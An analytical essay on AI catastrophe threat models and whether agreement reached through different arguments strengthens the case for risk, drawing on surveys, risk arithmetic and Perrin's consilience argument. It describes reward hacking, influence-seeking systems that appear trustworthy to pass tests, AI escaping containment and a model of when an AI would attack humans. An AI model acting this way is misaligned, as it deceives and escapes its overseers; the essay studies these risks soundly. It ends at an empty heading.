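# Does agreement on AI risk count for more when people reach it through different threat models?

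## What do people worried about an AI catastrophe agree on, and where do they differ?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, but they disagree about how. Some expect a single system to become far more capable than its makers and take control from them. Others expect people to gradually lose control of economies and governments without any attack. Still others worry mainly about what people will do with AI, such as a terrorist building a virus or a government deciding it has to strike first.

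This mix of agreement and disagreement could strengthen the case for concern or weaken it. If people reach the same worry through different reasoning, a mistake in one argument leaves the others standing. But people who are sure that something terrible is coming, and cannot agree on what, may share little more than a mood. They may have settled on the conclusion first and found the mechanisms afterwards. Anyone who gives weight to the number of informed people who are worried, as legislators and funders often do, has to choose between these interpretations or take a position in between.

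### The terms

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. In this debate it means an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, including the actors, the steps and the conditions. The mechanism is the central causal process in that account. "An engineered virus kills most of humanity" becomes a threat model only when somebody adds who makes the virus, what AI contributes that a textbook would not, and why the existing safeguards fail. The headline conclusion is the general claim that the threat models share, that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

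An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Catastrophe" alone is broader. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the philosophical arguments, *Artificial Intelligence*, uses "catastrophic risk" for globally devastating harm as well as for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe in this sense, but not an existential one if humanity recovered. People warning about AI often switch between the two meanings, which creates some of the apparent agreement among them.

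Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers and users did not intend. Minor cases have already occurred. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and a reward signal reinforces those that score well. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to steer a racing boat in circles because circling earned points, instead of trying to win. Even a sensible reward can leave a system with the wrong habit. Another system learned to collect shields as protection against monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. The boat failure was harmless, and it takes much more argument to show that misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Some threat models don't involve misalignment at all.

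### Five threat models

In the best-known threat model, a single superintelligence rises quickly and far outstrips human abilities. Its most prominent defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose conclusion is the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their argument starts from how developers train today's systems, adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right without understanding what those numbers encode. Training therefore shapes a system's inner drives only indirectly, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no nourishment. On this argument, a system with such stray drives and superhuman abilities would take the resources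 it needed, and people would lose out as orangutans do when they lose their forests, without any malice towards them.

At this point the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power and self-preservation. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how the machine would win. They treat the outcome as an "easy call" and the details as "hard calls". They compare this to a chess game against a strong engine, where people can predict that the engine will win but not which moves it will make.

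Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described a different threat in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay that later writers have treated as a standard alternative. In his scenario, many systems spread through the economy learn to seek influence. He wrote that the powerful system that takes its creators by surprise is "probably not what failure will look like". Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to gain people's trust. Stricter tests do not obviously help, because they reward systems for seeming trustworthy. Influence-seeking systems could do useful work for years before a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, set off a cascade of failures from which people could not recover.

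The same essay also describes a scenario in which AI systems never turn on their owners. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, but much worse at pursuing what those measures are meant to represent. In this scenario, police forces reduce the number of complaints rather than the number of crimes, and human judgement gradually stops influencing the outcome.

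This quieter scenario is close to the third threat model, a gradual loss of human control, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out most fully. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60% of national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence ends. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that have replaced their workers can use their wealth to shape law and public opinion. Firms and governments that hold back from replacing people lose ground to those that do not. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing any say over what happens,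 or they might become unable to pay for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues class a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in either case.

This would not require a machine to plot anything or a sudden jump in ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, treats them as a new class, separate from the sudden takeovers that most of the older literature describes.

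With deliberate misuse, the danger comes from people, and the AI may do exactly what its user wants. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that individuals or small groups will use AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and that large actors will use it to build a totalitarian state that nobody can overthrow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes a similar danger, which it calls human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence.

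The remaining threat model is war, where the danger is that AI changes the calculations of the people who can launch weapons. A nuclear-security specialist at the research institute RAND explained in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that new AI capabilities might convince leaders that they will lose if they hesitate, giving them "itchier trigger fingers" while humans remain formally in control. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, by the defence analyst Peter W. Singer (2026), cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer nevertheless thinks that the fear of an AI launching the missiles has drawn attention away from more realistic threats.

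Some people worry about more than one of the five threat models, so the models do not represent five groups who came to their views separately. Amodei also warns about AI systems that develop goals of their own, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, notes that Amodei has raised most of these dangers for years. In a January essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote that humanity could go extinct quickly, through a rogue AI, or slowly, through the process described in that paper.

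Christiano's position has moved between them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), however, he wrote that AI systems which take over AI research could set off a rapid intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. He expected people to lose control of the result permanently unless alignment methods became more robust. This resembles the stereotype he set aside in 2019, but *What failure looks like* had already allowed that very fast progress would bring his expectations closer to it, with the same basic problems unfolding inside one laboratory instead of across the world. He has changed his mind about how quickly and where this could happen,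 but his account of why training might produce systems that seek power has stayed much the same.

The differences matter most for remedies. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls for a globally coordinated ban on superintelligence, arguing that it would destroy everyone whichever country built it. Amodei wants export controls on advanced chips and legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment. A perfectly obedient system would remove most of what worries Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would also be very useful to a would-be dictator.

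### The 2023 extinction statement

People on different sides of these disputes have still signed the same statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares signed it. So did Amodei, whose company builds the kind of system they want governments to stop, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI.

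The sentence contains no mechanism, date or probability, which is presumably why such a range of people signed it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 95%. Bales and colleagues found little consensus on likelihood. A small and vocal group thinks extinction is the default outcome, other theorists think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and some doubt that the risk is significant at all.

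Recent warnings are blunter, but they are hard to combine because they cover different outcomes and rest on different assumptions. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported. The *Gradual Disempowerment* researcher thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. Christiano's figures are for loss of control, which he thinks many people might not survive, and they depend heavily on what he assumes about the response. His September statement gave 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three, all things considered. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. That figure leaves out the chance that governments or companies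 slow down, so it does not contradict the 15%. By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would make the decisions that count, and a president who tried to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen who took on the US military. Later that month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%.

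Hinton's argument at the same lectures shows how a person can worry about an AI catastrophe without much of a threat model. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as saying that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. That is a general reason to worry about control, but it doesn't identify the first step towards losing it.

### The survey of August 2020

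The clearest measurement of the disagreement is now six years old. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, and received 75 replies (56%). The questionnaire asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios".

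The five options are similar but not identical to the threat models above. One was the rapid rise of a single hostile superintelligence, which many readers associate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's 2019 essay. In the first, AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically. In the second, they pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some of their influence. The remaining two were misuse of AI and a war between humans that would not have led to catastrophe without AI.

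None of the five named scenarios stood out, with median answers all between 10% and 12.5%. The highest median, 20%, was for "other scenarios". (Medians need not add up to 100%, because a few very high answers can raise an average without changing the median.) Some respondents described what they had in mind under "other", and most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up.

Although the medians were nearly equal, few respondents spread their probability evenly across the scenarios. 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett compared the spread of answers with complete polarisation, in which respondents would split into six equal camps,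 each certain of its own option. The average distance from the mean would then be about 28 percentage points for every option. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, or roughly a third to two thirds of that.

However, respondents did not hold these views firmly. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about a fair die). They seem to have knowingly made different guesses about an open question, rather than split into rival schools.

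Respondents also agreed more than the figures for single scenarios suggest. The superintelligence scenario and the two from Christiano's essay all involve powerful, misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave the three together 50%. How united researchers look depends partly on how finely a questionnaire divides the scenarios.

Respondents had to assume the catastrophe when giving these numbers, so the numbers don't measure how likely they thought it was. Take a researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe 50% likely and gives misuse a 10% share of that. Her overall probability of a catastrophe through misuse is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A colleague who thinks a catastrophe only 5% likely and gives misuse a 60% share arrives at 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. Their questionnaire answers make her seem much less worried about misuse than he is, although she considers a catastrophe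 through misuse more likely. Most of the people Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to had also chosen to work on AI risk, so the replies show how that community divided over mechanisms and reveal little about AI researchers in general.

The survey predates ChatGPT by more than two years and *Gradual Disempowerment* by more than four, and opinions were already shifting when it went out. In it, 69% of respondents reported having lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned that respondents did not necessarily find the scenario less plausible in itself, since they might instead expect some other catastrophe to happen first. Christiano, whose essay supplied two of the alternatives, has since moved in the opposite direction, towards expecting an intelligence explosion within a few years.

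## Are several routes to catastrophe the same thing as several pieces of evidence for it?

An engineer inspecting an earth dam might list three ways it could fail: a flood could pour over the top, seeping water could wash out the earth inside, or an earthquake could crack it. The list helps the owner decide what to guard against, but it isn't evidence that this dam is in trouble, because most earth dams could fail in the same ways. Cloudy water at the foot of the dam and a rising level in a test well would be evidence of trouble, and both would indicate seepage. If three engineers then told the owner that the dam was unsafe, they might each have inspected it, or they might all have read the same report.

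People who say that many routes lead to an AI catastrophe may mean that it could happen in several ways, that several arguments support one claim, or that several people vouch for that claim. The numbers of ways, arguments and people can differ. Yudkowsky and Soares share one threat model, while Amodei has several. The 2023 extinction statement has many signatories but doesn't give a threat model.

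Routes and evidence also combine differently. The probabilities of different routes to catastrophe add up, after correcting for overlap. An argument's weight depends on how much more probable its evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When the evidence is people's agreement, its weight also depends on whether they formed their views separately.

Writing in *AI & Society*, Bales (2025) notes that Atoosa Kasirzadeh has explored a related threat model with a different framing and different evidence. He thinks this strengthens "the robustness of the case" for taking such threat models seriously. That is reasonable if the evidence really is different, but it would not follow merely from two people describing two ways for things to go wrong.

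### Pathways that can occur together

Suppose there are four pathways to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of catastrophe. If no two of them can happen together, the chances add up to 20%, the highest possible total. If they always happen together, the total is 5%.

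More pathways therefore raise the probability of catastrophe, unless the new ones occur only when the old ones do. If four independent pathways each have a 5% probability, adding a fifth at 5% raises the total from 18.5% to 22.6%. But adding the fifth does not confirm the estimates for the first four, which remain at 5% each, and any error in those estimates carries over into the total. If each were ten times too high, the correct total for the first four would be about 2%.

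A new pathway also adds to the total risk only if the list doesn't already cover it. Dividing "terrorists release an engineered virus" into one pathway for religious terrorists and another for political ones makes the list longer without making a catastrophe more likely.

The 5% figures here are invented, and better ones are hard to find. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key quantities, and they usually express their uncertainty by describing several scenarios instead of assigning probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that risk assessments often analyse pathways one at a time, which makes it hard to model how they combine and amplify one another. If an analyst puts the chance of an AI-related war at 5% by assuming that nothing else goes wrong, that figure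 is too low, because a large AI-assisted cyberattack could help to start a war, and no rule for combining the four figures will correct the error.

### Rival pictures of how AI will develop

Some disagreements are about which kind of future is coming, and only one of the candidates can be right. In that case the probability of a catastrophe is a weighted average:

P(C) = sum of P(M) × P(C|M)

Here C is a catastrophe, M is a picture of how AI will develop, and P(C|M) is the chance of a catastrophe if that picture is correct. The sum runs over all the pictures.

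Suppose someone assigns a 40% probability to a future in which one AI system leaps ahead of the rest, 30% to one in which many systems advance together, and 20% to one in which AI remains a tool that people use against each other. She thinks each would bring a 30% chance of catastrophe. These futures have a combined probability of 90%, so they contribute 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, to her total risk of catastrophe. The remaining 10% covers futures she hasn't thought of. Her total could therefore be anywhere from 27%, if all of those are safe, to 37%, if they all end in catastrophe.

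A colleague could divide the same 90% quite differently among the three pictures and still arrive at 27%, because the chance of catastrophe is the same under each. The two would disagree about how AI will develop but not about the risk. Their estimate is stable across these views, but that doesn't make it high. If the chance were 3% under every picture, they would agree just as firmly on a total between 2.7% and 12.7%.

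The calculation is informative only if the list of pictures is nearly complete. If she had put half of her credence in the named pictures instead of 90%, the total could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. The high median for "other scenarios" in the August 2020 survey suggests that the usual list is incomplete.

### Sotala's case for counting pathways

Kaj Sotala, who worked on the question for the Foundational Research Institute, has made the fullest case that the number of pathways matters. He was answering the common criticism that arguments for AI risk depend on every event in a long chain happening. For example, the AI would have to escape containment, then become powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone notices. Five such steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, have only a 33% chance of all happening.

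In reply, Sotala argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that several pathways could each lead to catastrophe on their own, so people would have to block all of them. An AI might gain a decisive advantage because a new algorithm suddenly makes use of a large stock of idle computing power, because machines design ever faster machines, or because AI systems design ever more intelligent ones. It might also gain that advantage gradually, as companies hand over one task after another to save money. Sotala pointed out that these pathways can contribute to one another, so they are neither independent nor mutually exclusive.

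The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two kinds of risk model. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires several conditions at once, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI is conjunctive, and Soares has argued for a disjunctive model. According to the entry, real disasters can combine the two.

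Sotala's later chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* does combine them. In his summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) concedes that critics are right to object to very specific scenarios with "lots of burdensome details", since each added detail makes a scenario less probable. He therefore builds scenarios from parts, taking an option from each of five lists: how great an advantage the AI gains, how capable it has to be before it turns on people, where its abilities come from, how it comes to act freely, and whether there is one AI or several. Some options are mundane. A company might release an AI because its competitors have, or an AI might officially remain an adviser while nobody dares to overrule it. In one of his examples, fairly weak systems attack early, with poor odds, because each expects a rival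 to move first.

Part of the extra risk in this analysis comes from defining the outcome more broadly. Sotala counts an advantage that would let the AI cause ten million deaths, even if it could not dominate the world, so some of his pathways lead to a catastrophe that humanity would survive.

Sotala states a more important limit himself in the full chapter, published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). He writes that most arguments for AI risk combine the claim that an AI could become capable of serious harm with the claim that it could act on values that conflict with humanity's. He divides only the capability claim into pathways and leaves the claim about values to other work.

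Suppose that each of four independent pathways has a 20% chance of making an AI capable enough, and that the chance of harmful values is 25% whichever pathway it takes. Each pathway to catastrophe then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, as in the earlier example. But the total probability of catastrophe is 14.8% instead of 18.5%, because all four pathways depend on the same 25% chance. Adding more pathways can never raise the total above 25%.

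A simple model in the chapter, which Sotala takes from Carl Shulman, shows why values affect every pathway. If P is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and U is how good an outcome is by its standards, then it attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it expects 40 from cooperating, it will attack once its chance of success passes 40%. If it values living people, and so expects 95 from cooperating, it will attack only once that chance passes 95%. A change in an AI's values therefore raises or lowers the danger from every pathway at once.

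Sotala's argument answers a critic who finds a flaw in one scenario and thinks that settles the matter. It does little against someone who doubts the claim about values, since one good objection to that claim would weaken every item on Sotala's list. Deliberate misuse doesn't depend on the claim, because the harmful values can be the user's, so adding it to the list could raise the total above 25%.

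### Counting the layers that could save us

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive. They consider an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each survival story is a way for one of these premises to fail. The first fails if the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment) or if people reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

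These stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To estimate the chance of that, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. The table shows some of their sample estimates. Each middle column gives the chance that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

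| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer and 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. They look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and loss of human autonomy, but not loss of political control alone, so their figures can't be compared with Christiano's estimates for the next few years.

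The risk estimate depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. Someone who thinks oversight would work half the time in general can't just enter 50% in the oversight column, because that figure applies to a world in which AI is already extremely powerful and misaligned. If oversight would work only 20% of the time there, the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 10%. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent", but they later accept that some of them overlap. For example, a strategic conflict between AI systems and people would make alignment less likely and oversight harder.

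Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the effect can be. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. After comparing seven alignment techniques, they tentatively conclude that many would fail under the same conditions. Safeguards that tend to fail together thus raise the chance of a catastrophe, whereas pathways that tend to occur together lower it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that the relations between the layers make destruction more probable than it first appears to someone with no view either way.

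A list of survival stories can also be incomplete, and any omission makes the risk look too high. In a commentary on the paper, Dung describes a future in which many powerful, misaligned AI systems hold one another in check and humanity survives, although no human oversees anything. Because an estimate can overlook such stories, he treats the survival method as giving an upper bound on the risk. An incomplete list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound. Adding an entry for "all other survival stories" doesn't help, because nobody can judge the probability of a story they haven't thought of.

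In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and add a fifth story for futures with many AI systems. They doubt that the remaining gap is large. Someone estimating whether a friend will skip a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and the friend will rarely have a reason that isn't on the list. But people know why friends skip parties because they have often seen it happen, and nobody has seen a civilisation encounter extremely powerful AI.

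The upper bound is also less secure than this exchange suggests. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that harm can accumulate. Before the financial crisis, linked institutions in the banking system gradually became fragile, and then a shock brought them down. Modest AI systems spread through the economy and government could do something similar, so a technical plateau might not prevent catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that systems able to cause extinction over centuries are too powerful to count as a plateau under their definition. That keeps the arithmetic correct but makes a technical plateau less plausible, because a plateau now has to rule out slow harm from modest systems as well.

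### Optimists also rely on different stories

People who expect humanity to survive are no more united about the mechanism than those who don't. A forum post, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, sorts the critics into five camps, one of which, the "Fizzlers", thinks that artificial superintelligence isn't coming. The critics' reasons can conflict. Someone who expects a technical plateau thinks that extremely powerful AI will never exist, whereas someone who trusts in oversight expects people to supervise it. Evidence of rapid progress weakens the case for a plateau without strengthening the case for oversight.

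Anyone who suspects that worried researchers started from a shared mood and found their mechanisms afterwards should suspect the optimists of the same. Likewise, if having several different stories counts as evidence for one side, it has to count for the other. Cappelen and colleagues hope their approach will put the burden of proof on the sceptics, who would have to explain how humanity survives. Dung's version is fairer because neither side can treat its own view as the default.

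A person who knows nothing about AI risk might give every item on a list a 50% chance. If she lists four independent pathways, any one of which would destroy humanity, she gets a 93.75% chance of destruction. If she lists four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity, she gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. The first figure is a lower bound and the second is an upper bound, so Dung regards the result as proof that at least one of the estimates is wrong. Her estimate changed because she used a different list, without her learning anything new about AI.

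## Why would agreement reached by different routes support a conclusion?

In 1840 the English historian and philosopher of science William Whewell coined the term "consilience", or "jumping together", of inductions for what he considered the best evidence a theory can have. It occurs when a hypothesis devised to explain one class of facts later turns out to explain a quite different class that nobody had in mind at the time. *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning* quotes him as writing that such agreement "can only arise from that being the point where truth resides".

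His example was Newton's theory of gravity, on which the pull between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. This law explained the orbits of the planets. In his history of science, Whewell praised Newton for going on to calculate the shape of the Earth, the tides and the precession of the equinoxes (a slow turning of the Earth's axis), as well as some effects that astronomers had not yet observed. Someone who only wanted to fit the orbits could have adjusted the law until it did, but there would have been no reason for the adjusted law to fit the tides as well.

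Consilience can show that a theory is close to the truth without showing that it is exactly right. Newton's law of gravity passed the test of consilience, but it gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong, and Einstein's theory replaced it in 1915. Whewell therefore went too far in thinking that only a true theory could pass.

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Philosophers most often discuss the case of Jean Perrin, a French physicist who set out in the early twentieth century to show that molecules exist. Chemists could already compare the weights of molecules, and knew that an oxygen molecule, if there was such a thing, weighed 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule. But as Perrin pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), the laws of chemistry would stay the same if every atom were a billion times smaller. To find the actual weights he needed Avogadro's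 number, which is the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen, or in the same volume of any other gas at the same temperature and pressure. Earlier physicists had estimated it from the viscosity of gases, with results from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²².

Perrin's first method treated grains of resin as if they were giant molecules. A gas gets thinner with height, and the heavier its molecules, the faster it thins. The density of oxygen at 0 °C halves with every 5 kilometres of height. Perrin expected grains suspended in water to do the same on a much smaller scale. He spent months separating a kilogram of gamboge, a yellow resin, to obtain a few tenths of a gram of grains of equal size, each less than a thousandth of a millimetre across.

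He then counted the grains at different heights under a microscope. In his most careful experiment, their number halved with every 6 thousandths of a millimetre of height. Since 5 kilometres is about 800 million times as far, each grain had to weigh about 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for its buoyancy in the water. Perrin worked out the weight of a grain from its size and density, which gave him the weight of a molecule. His answer for Avogadro's number was 68 × 10²². Within the margin of error, he got the same answer when he changed the resin, liquid, temperature and grain size. In glycerol, grains of a lighter resin collected at the top instead of the bottom, and he still got the same number.

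A second method used the movement of single grains. Small particles in a liquid never come to rest but jitter about in all directions, a motion that physicists call Brownian after the botanist Robert Brown. Einstein worked out how far a grain should wander if molecules were knocking it about:

mean square displacement along one axis = R × T × t / (3π × η × a × N)

R is a constant from the gas laws, T is the absolute temperature, t is the time, η is the viscosity of the liquid, a is the radius of the grain and N is Avogadro's number. Perrin could measure or look up everything except N. His most careful measurements first gave a value for N of 69 × 10²². His colleague René Costantin then found that grains move more slowly near the walls of the container, and measurements further away gave 64 × 10²². Einstein had also predicted how fast grains should rotate, though he didn't expect anyone to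 be able to check. Perrin made spheres large enough to turn slowly, tracked tiny cavities inside them, and got 65 × 10²².

Radioactivity has nothing to do with grains or liquids. Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, described how Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the particles that radium throws off, each of which becomes an atom of helium. One gram of radium emits 34 billion of them a second. Other measurements showed that it produces 0.039 cubic centimetres of helium in a year. A volume of 22,400 cubic centimetres of helium contains Avogadro's number of atoms, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

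N = 34 billion × 86,400 × 365 × 22,400 / 0.039, or about 62 × 10²².

The table shows some of the values in Perrin's Nobel lecture.

| Method | What the physicists measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| Resin grains in a column of liquid | How quickly the grains thin out with height | 68 |
| Brownian displacement | How far a grain wanders in a given time | 64 |
| Brownian rotation | How far a grain turns in a given time | 65 |
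| Blue of the sky | How strongly air scatters sunlight | 65 |
| Black-body radiation | The light that a hot enclosure gives off | 64 |
| Charged dust | The electric charge on microscopic specks | 61 |
| Radioactivity | The number of helium atoms in a known mass | 62 to 70 |

A mistake about the size of the resin grains would spoil the first three values but not the last, while a helium leak would spoil only the last. In *Atoms*, Perrin listed thirteen determinations, all between 60 and 75 × 10²². He concluded that their agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

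For a rough calculation, suppose molecules do not exist and each of the thirteen methods produces a number between 40 and 120 × 10²², with every value equally likely. The chance that all thirteen numbers would fall within 15 × 10²² of one another is about 1 in 50 million. This is generous to the sceptic, because without molecules there is no reason for the numbers to fall in that range at all. The calculation assumes that nothing else would push the methods towards the same wrong answer.

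The agreement was weaker evidence for the exact size of Avogadro's number. Perrin's thirteen values average about 66 × 10²², almost 10% above the modern value of 60.2 × 10²², and eleven of them are too high.

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon took Perrin's argument to be an inference to a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wesley Salmon* explains this with a story Salmon took from Hans Reichenbach. People live inside a translucent cube and see shadows moving on the ceiling and one wall. The two sets of shadows keep matching, so a scientist in the cube infers that something outside is producing both. There are in fact birds and a system of mirrors outside. Nancy Cartwright, whose view Mayo (1986) discusses, similarly thought that Perrin inferred the most probable cause of his results rather than the theory that would best explain them.

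Matching results make a common cause likely, but they don't show what it is. In Perrin's case, it is hard to think of anything but molecules that could make measurements of furnace light, resin grains and radium give the same number. When people agree that AI is dangerous, the common cause could be the danger itself or a shared outlook.

### Did the agreement do the work?

Some philosophers doubt this reading of Perrin's results. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, points out that Perrin's calculations take molecules for granted. For instance, to draw conclusions about molecules from resin grains, Perrin had to assume that a grain behaves like a very large molecule. Someone who doubted that molecules exist could therefore deny that he had measured anything about them.

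On van Fraassen's account, the theory's problem before Perrin was that nobody could measure some of its quantities by experiment. A good theory needs ways of measuring all its important quantities, and the different ways have to agree. Perrin met both demands. In van Fraassen's view, that made the theory properly empirical and showed physicists that it was the right one to keep developing, which is different from proving that molecules are real.

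However, the measurements could have disagreed even though scientists assumed the theory when making them, as van Fraassen's own history shows. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and could not reconcile them with Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. By 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science. Later, physicists who modelled gas molecules as smooth, rigid spheres predicted that a gas needs 1.67 times as much heat to warm it at constant pressure as at constant volume. Experiments gave 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

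Van Fraassen addresses this worry about circularity with a rule from the philosopher Clark Glymour. A measurement tests a hypothesis only if some other possible result, interpreted with the same theory, would have refuted it. Perrin's measurements meet this condition, van Fraassen argues, because Perrin used the theory to calculate Avogadro's number from each experiment, but the theory did not imply that the answers would match.

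That leaves a narrower disagreement. Perrin noted that a physicist could combine two of his equations to eliminate Avogadro's number, then use the light from a furnace to predict how fast resin grains spread through water, without mentioning molecules. Van Fraassen thinks this shows how empirical the work was. Somebody who believes in molecules can also explain why the prediction succeeds, which is a good reason to prefer Salmon's interpretation.

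Robert Hudson raises a different objection in *The Reality of Jean Perrin's Atoms and Molecules* (2020), arguing that philosophers have mistaken calibration for robustness. In calibration, a scientist trusts one method and checks the others against it, as someone might check cheap thermometers against a good one. If the cheap ones agree with the good one, that shows they work, but it adds little to what the good one already showed about the temperature.

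Perrin did rank his methods. He thought he could make the measurements on resin grains more precise, whereas the values from gas viscosity would always depend on doubtful simplifications. But he also said in his Nobel lecture that people would be convinced if "entirely different paths" led to the same molecular sizes. Other methods could also be used to correct the grain measurements, so these were not simply the standard for the rest. When Einstein noticed that Perrin's value differed from the one Max Planck had calculated from black-body radiation, he suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of his grains and asked him to check.

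Hudson's objection still matters for AI. If one argument for danger is much more reliable than the rest, its quality matters more than the number of weaker arguments for the same conclusion.

### What a new route has to add

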